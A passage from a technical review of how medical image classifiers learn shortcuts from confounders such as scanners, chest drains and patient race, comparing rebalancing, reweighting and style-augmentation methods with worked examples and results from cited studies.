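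Müller and Berens attribute the differences between datasets partly to the nature of the confounders. A simpler explanation may be the difficulty of the diagnosis. In the worked example at the start, the classifier relied on the scanner only when the scanner matched the diagnosis more often than the disease signs did. With distance correlation and rebalancing, the probe identified the main label correctly in 93% of digit images, 80% of pleural effusion images and 94% of drusen images. These percentages roughly match the confounding strengths at which protection began to help.

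A model can still rely on the confounder at lower strengths, even when the gain in AUROC is small. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained classifiers for pleural effusion at ten confounding strengths, with the direction of the X-ray beam as the confounder. They then used an image generator to redraw each test image as if the beam had come from the other direction. This changed 11% of predictions at the lowest strength and 47% at 95% strength. AUROC on real images stayed between 72% and 84% throughout.

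### Training time

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing took 2 minutes to converge on a single graphics card, compared with 6 minutes for ordinary training. Distance correlation took 14 minutes alone and 3 with rebalancing. Adversarial training took 19 minutes alone and 8 with rebalancing. MINE, which has to train a second network, took 52 minutes. On the digits, MINE took more than eight hours, compared with one minute for rebalancing.

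Rebalancing enlarges the training set, so each pass through the data takes longer, but on chest X-rays it needed only two passes, compared with nine for ordinary training. The difference in training time matters little when training takes an hour, but more when developers have to try many values of $\lambda$ or train a much larger network.

### Limits of the benchmark

Each experiment had one binary confounder, and the team knew its value for every training image. The representation had only four numbers, and the networks were small and started without pretraining. With hundreds of features, a dependence penalty may be harder to estimate, and a final layer has more features from which to infer the confounder. The inverted test sets came from the same sources as the originals, so the results do not show how the models would perform at a new hospital.

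Ordinary training may look worse in this comparison than in practice, because all schemes except the adversarial ones gave the network a second head that learned to recognise the confounder. This head forced the encoder to extract the confounder, and most diagnostic classifiers don't have one.

The data also suited rebalancing because they included far more rare examples than many medical datasets do. In the 2024 version of the chest X-ray experiment, each rare combination had 546 images and each common one had 10,400.

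### Simulated brain images

Real images may always contain confounders that nobody knows about. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by generating 2,002 three-dimensional brain MRIs with the SimBA tool. They deformed an average brain to create individual anatomy, then deformed one region further to represent a disease. As a confounder, they deformed another region in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. This region was either next to the disease or in the opposite hemisphere. They also made a third version of every brain without the confounder.

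The study measured how much more often the network detected the disease in brains with the confounder than in brains without it, then subtracted the small gap that remained when no confounder was present. It also trained a network with unlearning, which is related to adversarial training and makes the encoder's features useless for predicting the confounder.

| Training | Gap, confounder nearby | Gap, confounder far away |
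|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Unlearning | 12.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Reweighting | 0.4 points | −0.8 points |

Reweighting almost eliminated the gap, but unlearning did not, even though its confounder head ended at chance. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the features for the disease and the nearby confounder may have been too similar to separate. The confounder head may also have missed information about the confounder that the disease head could still use. When no confounder was present, unlearning lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%, so applying it as a precaution can do harm.

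With the nearby confounder, reweighting lowered overall accuracy from 87.7% to 84.3%, but most of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. The ordinary network reached only 84.8% on the brains without a confounder.

Stanley and colleagues also tried separate models for brains with and without the confounder. These had a gap of 23 points even in the version without the confounder, because each model learned from a different mix of healthy and diseased brains. The study covered only one kind of network and one confounder at a time, and the team does not expect the results to carry over directly to real data.

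### Comparisons from later in 2026

Nadir and colleagues tested reweighting on a frozen, pretrained encoder, training only a simple classifier on its features. They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever combination of diagnosis and confounder the model handles worst. For detecting a collapsed lung, with medical devices as the confounder, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 35.6% to 71.0%. Their own method, SpurCon, trains a small network to give similar features to images with the same diagnosis, especially images of the same patient that differ in the confounder. SpurCon reached 73.0% on the same task, but it also uses reweighting, so the rest of the method added about two percentage points.

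In skin cancer photographs with rulers as the confounder, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.6%, and SpurCon reached 65.0%. The smallest combination of diagnosis and ruler presence had only 27 test images. Reweighting also lowered average accuracy from 98.2% to 74.8%, but 98.2% of the test images were benign, so a classifier could get the original score by calling every lesion benign. AUROC fell by only 3 points.

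Rebalancing worked much less well in the study by Xing and colleagues. At 95% confounding strength, the rarest combination had 31 of the 5,904 images. Switching the beam direction changed 59% of predictions after ordinary training and 47% after oversampling. That difference is smaller than the 20-point standard deviation of the ordinary result. Adding generated images of the other beam direction to the training set reduced the share of changed predictions to 12%.

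At the two lower strengths tested, oversampling made predictions change more often. This may partly be an effect of the measure, which counts how often a prediction crosses 50%. Only about one in eight training images showed an effusion, so the ordinary model probably gave most patients a probability too far below 50% to cross it.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* compares several methods for detecting collapsed lungs when chest drains are the confounder, with a confounding strength of 75%. On test images where the correlation was completely reversed, a model trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 23%. This is a severe failure for such a moderate strength, but drains are much easier to see than a collapsed lung. A conditional adversarial method reached 68%. Freezing the encoder and retraining only the final layer on a small balanced set reached 45%, with a standard deviation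 of 12 points. The study did not train the whole network on rebalanced data, so it doesn't show whether that would have matched the adversarial method.

Recalibrating the ordinary model's probabilities, without changing the model itself, gave the best result for this network, 73%. The recalibration was done separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The researchers conclude that the encoder had learned useful disease features and that the final layer was the main problem. But recalibration has an advantage over the other methods because it uses every new patient's drain label, and the reversed test set contained only about 50 images.

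## How style augmentation changes appearance and keeps the diagnosis

Unlike disentanglement and rebalancing, style augmentation changes the training images. An image's style is its appearance, such as contrast, colour and texture, and its content is the anatomy and its arrangement. Each time an image is used in training, the algorithm gives it a new random style but keeps its label. If scanner A produces brighter images and most of its patients have the disease, brightness predicts disease in the original images. Once brightness varies at random, it no longer predicts disease, so the network can't lower its loss by using it.

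Style augmentation needs no confounder labels. It could also work under worst-case confounding, where rebalancing is impossible, because an image from scanner A can be made to look like one from scanner B even if scanner B was never used on a diseased patient. But the random changes have to be large enough to hide the difference between scanners. Suppose scanner A's images are all 20 grey levels brighter than scanner B's, and the algorithm shifts each image's brightness by a random amount between −50 and 50. Brightness then carries no information about the scanner in 80% of images, but it still identifies the scanner in the other 20%, where the value is possible for only one of the two.

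### Texture bias

Much of the interest in style augmentation comes from a finding about everyday photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and were the standard classifiers at the time. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 network only 22%. The team then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81% of the time.

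Later studies dispute the general claim. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in these images also filled the background, which gave it an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. After shuffling, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, a vision transformer (a newer architecture that relates distant parts of the image to each other) kept 64%, and people kept 76%.

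*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that removing the background texture from the test images raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. That training may therefore partly teach networks to ignore backgrounds. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score is only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The original finding still has some support from *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which reported in October that standard image encoders favour texture on a similar test, and that training with language shifts them towards shape.

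The case for style augmentation in medicine doesn't depend on whether networks generally prefer texture. The networks trained on breast MRI and on COVIDx learned field strength, contrast or sharpness because these features predicted the label, and a network without that preference could do the same.

### Changing the pixels directly

The simplest transformation takes an image $x$ and returns

$$x' = a\,x + b,$$

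with new random numbers $a$ for contrast and $b$ for brightness each time. Microscope slides need a variant, because laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the resulting colours differ between hospitals. Stain jitter converts each pixel's colour into amounts of the two dyes, changes these amounts at random and converts them back into a colour. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, applied it to Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from several hospitals.

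Small random changes leave some of the original style behind, as in the brightness example. In *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model*, Zunaed, Haque and Hasan (2024) instead replace each chest X-ray's brightness and contrast entirely. They rescale the image to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then give it a new mean and standard deviation drawn at random from the range of possible pixel values. This does not affect finer differences in texture.

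### Adaptive instance normalisation

Texture is easier to change inside a network. An early layer produces many feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) gives the example of a map that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of these strokes has a high average on this map, wherever the strokes are.

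Their method takes a content image and a style image and passes both through the first layers of a fixed network. For each feature map $h$ of the content image and the matching map $s$ of the style image, it computes

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(h,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\mu(s),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the map. A second network, the decoder, turns the result back into a picture. This picture shows the objects of the content image in the style of the other.

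Suppose a map has four positions with the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the style image's map has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, multiplying by 10 and adding 30 gives the new values 16, 28, 32 and 44. The pattern is still weakest and strongest in the same places, but its average strength and spread now come from the style image.

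The operation also discards information. If another patient's values are all 10 higher, at 13, 19, 21 and 27, the output is again 16, 28, 32 and 44. The output would lose any sign of a disease that raises this map evenly across the whole image.

### MixStyle

Repainting pictures requires a decoder. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, avoid this by changing feature maps inside the classifier while it trains. MixStyle pairs each image with another from the same batch and blends their statistics with a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

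$$h'=\sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\mu_{\text{mix}},\qquad
\begin{aligned}\sigma_{\text{mix}}&=w\,\sigma(h)+(1-w)\,\sigma(s)\\ \mu_{\text{mix}}&=w\,\mu(h)+(1-w)\,\mu(s)\end{aligned}$$

With $w=0.7$, the map in the example gets a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 6.5, and its values become 6.9, 14.7, 17.3 and 25.1. The map keeps the first image's label. By default, MixStyle is active in half of the training passes, and $w$ is usually close to 0 or 1. Developers switch MixStyle off after training.

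These defaults weaken a correlation between style and diagnosis without removing it. In the scanner example with 95% confounding strength, applying MixStyle at one layer with partners from the other scanner leaves half of the images unchanged. If we treat $w$ as always 0 or 1, half of the rest also keep their own style, so only a quarter take on the other scanner's. Style and diagnosis then still agree in $0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.05\approx73\%$ of cases. If there are no scanner labels and partners are chosen at random, the figure is about 84%. The disease signs in that example were right 80% of the time, so the classifier would follow them when partners come from the other scanner, but would follow scanner style when partners are random.

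### Fourier amplitudes, random filters and adversarial styles

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. One family of methods takes two images, replaces the low-frequency amplitudes of the first with those of the second, and keeps the phases $\varphi$ of the first:

$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(A'\,e^{i\varphi(x)}\right)$$

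Here $A'$ is the combined amplitudes and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the transform back to an image. Low frequencies carry overall brightness and gradual shading, while the phases largely determine where edges are, so the output has the anatomy of the first image and the broad tones of the second. Exchanging high-frequency amplitudes is riskier. *Style Content Decomposition-based Data Augmentation for Domain Generalizable Medical Image Segmentation* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares several augmentations for outlining the heart on MRI. In one of its tests, a method that blends amplitudes did worse than no style augmentation, which Shen, Cao and colleagues attribute to the high frequencies.

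A random convolution needs only one image. It draws a small filter $K$ with random weights and replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood:

$$x'(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Structures much larger than the filter keep their outlines, while finer texture changes. If the filter's weights sum to a negative number, light and dark areas swap. That is a drastic change for an X-ray, where air looks dark and fluid looks light.

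Adversarial methods search for the styles that the current model handles worst. If $T_s(x)$ is image $x$ in style $s$, they aim for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{s}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T_s(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

*Complex Style Image Transformations for Domain Generalization in Medical Images* (Spanos, Arsenos and colleagues, 2024) builds on MaxStyle, which adds random noise to blended statistics like those of MixStyle. MaxStyle then takes an adversarial step, adjusting the noise to raise the loss. In principle this is a good way to find shortcuts, since the most damaging style often removes or reverses a cue the model relies on. But hiding the disease also raises the loss, so the search needs limits. Spanos and colleagues also mix fractal patterns into the images, and had to keep this mixing weak to stop the adversarial step from producing badly corrupted images.

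### The consistency loss

With augmentation alone, the network sees different styles of an image at different times, and the loss compares each prediction only with the label. A consistency loss also compares the predictions with each other. For two versions $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same image, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x_1),y)+\mathcal{L}(f(x_2),y)\big]+\lambda\,d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big),$$

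where $d$ measures how far apart the predictions are. Zunaed and colleagues use two such terms. One is the squared difference between the encoder's final feature maps, and the other is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a model gives a diseased patient a 90% probability of disease in one style and 60% in another. Its average label loss is 0.31, the same as that of a model that gives 73.5% in both styles, so augmentation alone does not favour either model. The symmetric divergence between the two styles' predictions is 0.27 for the first model and zero for the second. If style were fully random and data unlimited, the label loss would be enough, because the best predictions would not depend on style. In practice the randomisation is incomplete and networks memorise images, so adding the divergence to the loss can make a difference.

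The consistency loss also comes closer to counterfactual invariance, as Veitch and colleagues define it, because two styled versions of an image can stand in for scans of the same patient from two scanners. It applies to each patient separately, unlike an independence penalty.

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) proves that a model minimises the loss at a new site if it minimises the loss on its training data, it gives identical predictions for all pairs of images that differ only in features irrelevant to the label, and the training data contain all the relevant features found at the new site. Real augmentations produce only some of these pairs. In the paper's tests on Camelyon17, adding any of seven consistency losses to stain jitter improved results by 1 to 4 percentage points over stain jitter alone. With a generic set of augmentations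 that included rotation and resizing, two of the seven did worse than augmentation alone, though by less than the variation between runs.

A consistency loss can also do harm. If restyling blurs away a small nodule, a model trained with augmentation alone can still use the nodule wherever it is visible. The consistency loss penalises the model for using it, because its predictions for the original and restyled images then differ.

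### Covering the confounder and sparing the disease

Style augmentation has to change the confounder's traces in the image and preserve the signs of disease. Gao and colleagues use a linear model to show why both conditions matter. In their model, $p$ features differ between sites. A few of these are useful at every site, and the rest are spurious. There are $D$ training sites with unlimited data from each, and $R$ is the error that results from ignoring the useful ones among the $p$ features. The table shows how much the expected error at new sites exceeds that of the best possible model.

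| What training randomises | Extra error at new sites |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only features unrelated to site | At least $R\,(1-D/p)$ |
| All features that differ between sites | Exactly $R$ |
| Only the spurious ones | Falls towards zero, roughly as $(\log D)/D$ |

With 505 site-dependent features and 50 training hospitals, for example, the first row gives at least 90% of $R$. Flipping images is an augmentation of this kind, since it does not hide which hospital an image came from. Randomising everything is no better, however many hospitals contribute data. On Camelyon17, stain colour is spurious, but some useful tumour features also differ between hospitals because one hospital had more patients with advanced cancer. Stain jitter changes the colour without changing these tumour features. Augmentations that combine two slides can mix the shapes of their cells, which Gao and colleagues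 suggest is one reason some of these augmentations lowered performance.

Style augmentation does not remove a confounder such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray. The letters stay readable after a change of brightness, contrast or texture, and exchanging amplitudes preserves the phases that determine where their edges are. If the marker agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of images before augmentation, it still does afterwards. Augmentation may even increase the network's reliance on the marker, just as the knee X-ray network learned another cue when researchers blocked one. Style augmentation also fails to remove chest drains, pacemaker wires and rulers, or a patient's sex where it shows in the anatomy. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* describes blue and purple markings on the skin as a shortcut in classifying skin lesions. Colour jitter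 would change the colour of these markings but leave them in the image. Such confounders need cropping, masking or generated images that add or remove the object.

Style augmentation is likely to remove signs of disease when doctors recognise the disease by texture or density. A random filter may erase the fine network of lines that can appear in lung fibrosis, and random changes to brightness and contrast may hide the loss of bone density in osteoporosis. Burgert and colleagues tested networks on five medical datasets. Converting images to grey lowered accuracy substantially on most of them, and smoothing away texture lowered it moderately on tissue slides and blood cells. These drops show that the networks used colour and texture, which may reflect hospital-specific staining as well as real signs of disease. Still, experts identify blood cells partly by their colour and grain, so randomising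 these freely would be a mistake.

The effect of MixStyle also depends on where it is applied in the network. Zhou and colleagues tested it on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three of these and testing on the fourth. Accuracy was 79.5% with ordinary training and 82.8% with MixStyle after each of the first three of the network's four blocks. Also adding it after the last block lowered accuracy to 75.6%. The final layer predicts the label from the average of each feature map in the last block, so changing those averages directly changes the evidence for the label.

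The two conditions can conflict. If a scanner and the disease both raise contrast, changing the contrast cannot remove the scanner's effect while keeping the disease's.

### Separating style from content

All these methods assume that style and content can be separated, which is only approximately true. Kim and colleagues found that networks' accuracy at recognising a transferred texture correlated with their accuracy on pure shapes, which suggests that style transfer also transfers some shape.

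StyCona, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, uses a different decomposition and changes both parts. It treats an image as a table of pixel values and writes it as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column $u_k$ and one row $v_k$:

$$x=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

StyCona treats the weights $\sigma_k$, called singular values, as the style and the patterns as the content. To change the style, it blends the weights with those of a second image, $\sigma_k'=a\,\sigma_k+(1-a)\,\tilde\sigma_k$, with a random $a$ between 0 and 1. To change the content, it blends the columns or rows of 16 randomly chosen patterns with those of the second image in the same way.

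This separation is not exact either. Multiplying all pixels by the same number changes only the weights, as it should, but changing the brightness by adding the same number to all pixels generally changes the patterns too.

Shen and colleagues trained a network to outline parts of the heart on one type of MRI and tested it on another. They measured overlap with the correct outlines using the Dice score, which is 100% for a perfect match. The score was 66.0% without StyCona, 69.0% with only style changes, 72.3% with only content changes and 73.4% with both. The version that Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) published in July under the same title covers heart MRI and photographs of the retina. *ConStyX* (2025) also changes style and content, and limits the influence of features that augmentation has distorted too much.

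Most of this work concerns segmentation, where the network outlines an organ or lesion. The hospital an image came from does little to predict where the outline runs, so a higher Dice score shows that a model can handle unfamiliar images, but not that it has stopped relying on a shortcut. Changing an image's content is also riskier for a classifier. Shen and colleagues found that blending 32 patterns instead of 16 added so much noise at some boundaries that the correct outline might no longer apply. A diagnosis can depend on a much smaller detail, and blending in patterns from a healthy patient could remove it while the image is still labeled "diseased".

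## What augmentation has done to shortcut reliance in experiments

Most studies of augmentation report accuracy on images from hospitals that did not contribute training data. Far fewer measure how much the predictions depend on a particular confounder, for example by changing the scanner or the lighting and counting how many predictions change. Better accuracy at new hospitals is only indirect evidence that a model relies less on shortcuts, because it can score well there by using a confounder that also correlates with the diagnosis at those hospitals.

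### Accuracy on images from other hospitals

In *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation*, Yamashita, Long and colleagues (2021) repainted microscope images of tissue in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Their method, STRAP, does this with adaptive instance normalisation and trains the network only on the repainted images. In the first task, the network learned to distinguish two genetic subtypes of colorectal cancer using images from 100 patients at one hospital, and the team tested it on images from 100 patients in a collection that covers 18 institutions. In the second task, the network learned to detect breast cancer in Camelyon17 slides from four hospitals, and the team tested it on slides from a fifth.

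They compared paintings with other sources of style and with two standard methods: stain normalisation, which adjusts all slides to the same colouring, and stain augmentation, which varies the colouring at random.

| Training images | Cancer subtype, AUROC | Breast cancer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style of paintings | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| Style of everyday photographs | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| Style of other slides | 82.2% | 83.1% |
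| Stain augmentation | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| Stain normalisation | 76.5% | 63.1% |

Restyling slides with paintings worked best, although the results look nothing like real tissue. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that paintings offer more varied styles than slides do. Stronger restyling also worked better. At 60% strength, the AUROC for cancer subtype was 84.6%. These two tasks evidently needed little of the texture and colour that the paintings replaced.

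All the training patients in the first task came from the same hospital, so its results can't show that STRAP removed a hospital shortcut. The team also restyled the test images with everyday photographs, which comes closer to measuring reliance on style. AUROC fell by about 5 points for STRAP, 9 for stain augmentation and 13 for stain normalisation. STRAP was therefore less sensitive to style, but it had also trained on very similar images.

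Zunaed and colleagues applied style randomisation to chest X-rays. They trained on two American datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested on three others. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the findings that each test dataset shares with the training data. The last row gives the full method's result when trained on images from the same source as the test dataset.

| Training | BRAX | NIH | VinDr-CXR |
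|---|---|---|---|
| No style changes | 73.1% | 81.1% | 84.8% |
| Random brightness and contrast | 76.1% | 81.9% | 86.4% |
| Full method | 77.3% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| Full method, same source as test images | 83.3% | 85.4% | 95.2% |

Randomising brightness and contrast alone produced roughly half to three quarters of the improvement. The rest came from style changes inside the network and the two consistency losses. The full method still scored 3 to 7 points below a model trained on images from the same source.

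Zunaed and colleagues also repeated the experiment with training on CheXpert alone. The full method raised AUROC by 3.5 to 4.5 points on the three test datasets, compared with 1.5 to 4.2 points when it trained on both training datasets. The gain therefore did not depend on removing a shortcut between datasets, although removing shortcuts within CheXpert, such as those from scanner differences, could still have contributed.

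The strength of the style changes inside the network hardly affected the detection of enlarged hearts, but it mattered much more for lung lesions, a category that includes small nodules. This fits the concern that restyling can hide small signs of disease. Increasing the width of the input images from 224 to 384 pixels raised AUROC for lung lesions on BRAX from 60% to 65%.

### The same tissue on several scanners

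When researchers scan one specimen on several machines, the tissue and diagnosis stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the scanner, apart from small errors in aligning the images. A new hospital, by contrast, changes many things at once. Counterfactual invariance refers to the same-specimen comparison, which requires neither diagnostic labels nor an image generator. Pathology is well suited to it because a laboratory can rescan a slide without involving the patient.

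For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and took ten regions from each slide, which gave 480 tissue samples with five images each. The scanners overlapped heavily when the team plotted the features of all images together, but formed clearly separate groups when the team plotted how each image differed from a reference scanner's image of the same tissue.

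They then trained networks on other slides, from only two of the five scanners, to outline cancer and the tissue around it. Their method, SimCons, adds a consistency loss to an existing style augmentation. For each of the ten pairs of scanners, they measured how well the predicted outlines for the same tissue agreed. The last column gives the overlap between predicted and correct outlines on a separate test set. All numbers are Dice scores.

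| Training | Average agreement | Worst pair | Correct outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style augmentation | 84.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Colour jitter | 86.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Colour jitter, SimCons | 89.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Random staining | 88.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Random staining, SimCons | 90.2% | 84.9% | 81.8% |
| Fourier amplitudes | 88.1% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Fourier amplitudes, SimCons | 90.3% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

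Every augmentation made the predictions depend less on the scanner, and the consistency loss reduced that dependence further. The loss helped most on the worst pair of scanners, where it added 3 to 5 points.

High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that labels everything as background produces predictions that agree perfectly. Ryu and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they varied the weight $\lambda$ of the consistency loss. Agreement and accuracy both improved as $\lambda$ increased to 0.3, but above that, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell.

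This is good evidence that augmentation can reduce sensitivity to the scanner. But the team did not correlate scanner with tissue type in the training data, so relying on the scanner would have done little to improve the network's predictions. A true scanner shortcut would probably be harder to suppress.

### Geometric distortion and patient characteristics

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tested whether augmentation reduces reliance on race, age and sex. They used geometric changes that leave style largely intact, rotating chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees in either direction, slanting them by up to 45 degrees, shrinking them to as little as 40% of their size and applying a fisheye distortion. The main experiment used 194,359 X-rays of 44,953 patients from MIMIC-CXR, and the networks had to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia and fluid in the lungs.

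The team first trained networks to recognise patient characteristics. With distorted images, AUROC fell from 95% to 83% for recognising Black patients and from 94% to 71% for Asian patients. For sex, it fell only from 99.2% to 98.6%.

They then trained networks to detect the ten findings and measured the disparities in performance between groups of patients. They also tried distorting only the test images, with an ordinary network analysing twelve distorted copies of each X-ray and averaging its predictions. The table gives the disparities in percentage points, averaged over the ten findings.

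| Measure and method | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ordinary | 5.5 | 20.8 | 2.7 |
| Error rate, distorted training images | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| Error rate, distorted test images | 4.7 | 18.1 | 2.3 |
| AUROC, ordinary | 4.0 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| AUROC, distorted training images | 3.5 | 12.5 | 1.4 |

With distorted training images, disparities in error rate fell by 5.45% for race, 13.94% for age and 22.22% for sex, but the absolute reductions were only 0.3, 2.9 and 0.6 points. The intervals are also wide. For age, the interval runs from −6 to 48 points before augmentation and from −4 to 40 points after it. Across five measures of disparity for each of the three characteristics, ten of the fifteen values fell and five rose, including the AUROC disparities for age and sex.

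Wang and colleagues propose that distortion hides demographic features and so prevents the network from using them as shortcuts. If this were the main reason error-rate disparities fell, they should have fallen most for the characteristic that distortion hides best. But distortion hid race best and sex least, and the disparity fell by the smallest percentage for race and the largest for sex. Groups can also have different error rates for reasons other than shortcuts, such as differences in how common or severe a disease is.

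The team also froze the networks that detect findings and trained probes to predict race, age and sex from their features. The probes were less accurate when the networks had been trained on distorted images. This is evidence that those networks encode less demographic information, but they may not rely on it any less when detecting findings. The team recommends further tests, such as resampling the test set.

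Augmentation lowered the AUROC for the ten findings from 74.4% to 72.4%. Part of that loss could come from the model relying less on shortcuts, but shrinking an X-ray to 40% also destroys detail that doctors need.

Wang and colleagues compared augmentation with balanced training data, separate models for each group, adversarial training, two penalties on differences between groups, and a related method called FairALM. No method was clearly best. Augmentation performed about as well as the others without needing demographic labels, and adding it to them reduced disparities further.

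The study reports larger effects for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, using milder distortions. Disparities in error rate fell by 53% between age groups and by 31% between the sexes. But the dataset, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), had only 272 patients, and only about a fifth of the scans were used for testing. Neither age nor sex was significantly associated with the diagnosis, so neither offered the network much of a shortcut. The ordinary network's error rates differed by more than 25 percentage points between groups, which may largely reflect the small test set.

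### Race in degraded images

Five of the six researchers behind *Drop the shortcuts* had worked on an earlier study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), which gives reason to doubt how much any distortion can hide. The team trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race, and the networks reached AUROCs of 91–99% on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on. The team then degraded the images to find out what the networks were using.

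AUROC for recognising race was still 74–80% on noisy images and 64–72% on blurred ones. It stayed above 95% at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. In most cases, the networks recognised race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. When the team removed the low frequencies, which contain broad shapes and shading, the networks still recognised race in pictures that radiologists could no longer identify as X-rays.

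These results make it unlikely that style augmentation could hide race completely. Changing contrast or exchanging low-frequency amplitudes leaves the high frequencies in place, which alone are enough for a model to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can isolate and remove this information, and recommend checking models for unequal performance instead.

The two studies are compatible. Distortion made race harder to recognise in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the networks still recognised it better than they detected the ten findings. Loss of resolution may explain part of the effect, because an X-ray 224 pixels wide shrinks to about 90 pixels when scaled to 40% of its width. Neither study shows how much a diagnostic network uses race.

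### Planted confounders

Researchers can measure shortcut reliance more directly by adding a confounder to the training images, since they then know where it is and how strongly it predicts the diagnosis. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) did this with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and photographs of skin lesions. They added either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random position, and tested the networks on balanced test sets.

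The table shows how much more often the networks detected disease in images that followed the training pattern than in images that went against it. A gap of 100 points means the confounder completely determined whether the network detected the disease. Confounding strength was 95%, except in the last row, where the training images had no added confounder.

| Training | X-rays: noise | Fixed square | Random square | Skin: noise | Fixed square | Random square |
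|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 91 | 79 | 96 | 86 | 70 |
| Small rotations and flips | 90 | 78 | 81 | 94 | 21 | 55 |
| CutOut | 95 | 91 | 64 | 95 | 58 | 44 |
| MixUp | 93 | 99 | 69 | 95 | 94 | 76 |
| CutMix | 98 | 33 | 14 | 92 | 31 | 13 |
| Ordinary, no confounder | 13 | 2 | 2 | 41 | 6 | 5 |

CutOut blanks out part of an image. MixUp blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels according to the area of the patch. CutMix greatly reduced reliance on the squares, but none of the methods did much to reduce reliance on the noise.

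The way the labels mix probably explains this. Suppose every diseased image contains noise and no healthy image does. If CutMix covers 30% of a healthy image with a diseased patch, 30% of the pixels are noisy and the label is 30% diseased, so noise still predicts the label perfectly. A square breaks this pattern because the patch usually contains all or none of it. MixUp fades the square and reduces the diseased share of the label by the same proportion, so the square remains just as informative.

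Augmentation sometimes increased shortcut reliance. When noise agreed with the diagnosis in 85% of skin images, the gap was 27 points after ordinary training and 49 to 68 points with the four augmentations. Boland and colleagues did not test style augmentation. Adding random noise to every training image would be the obvious remedy for this confounder.

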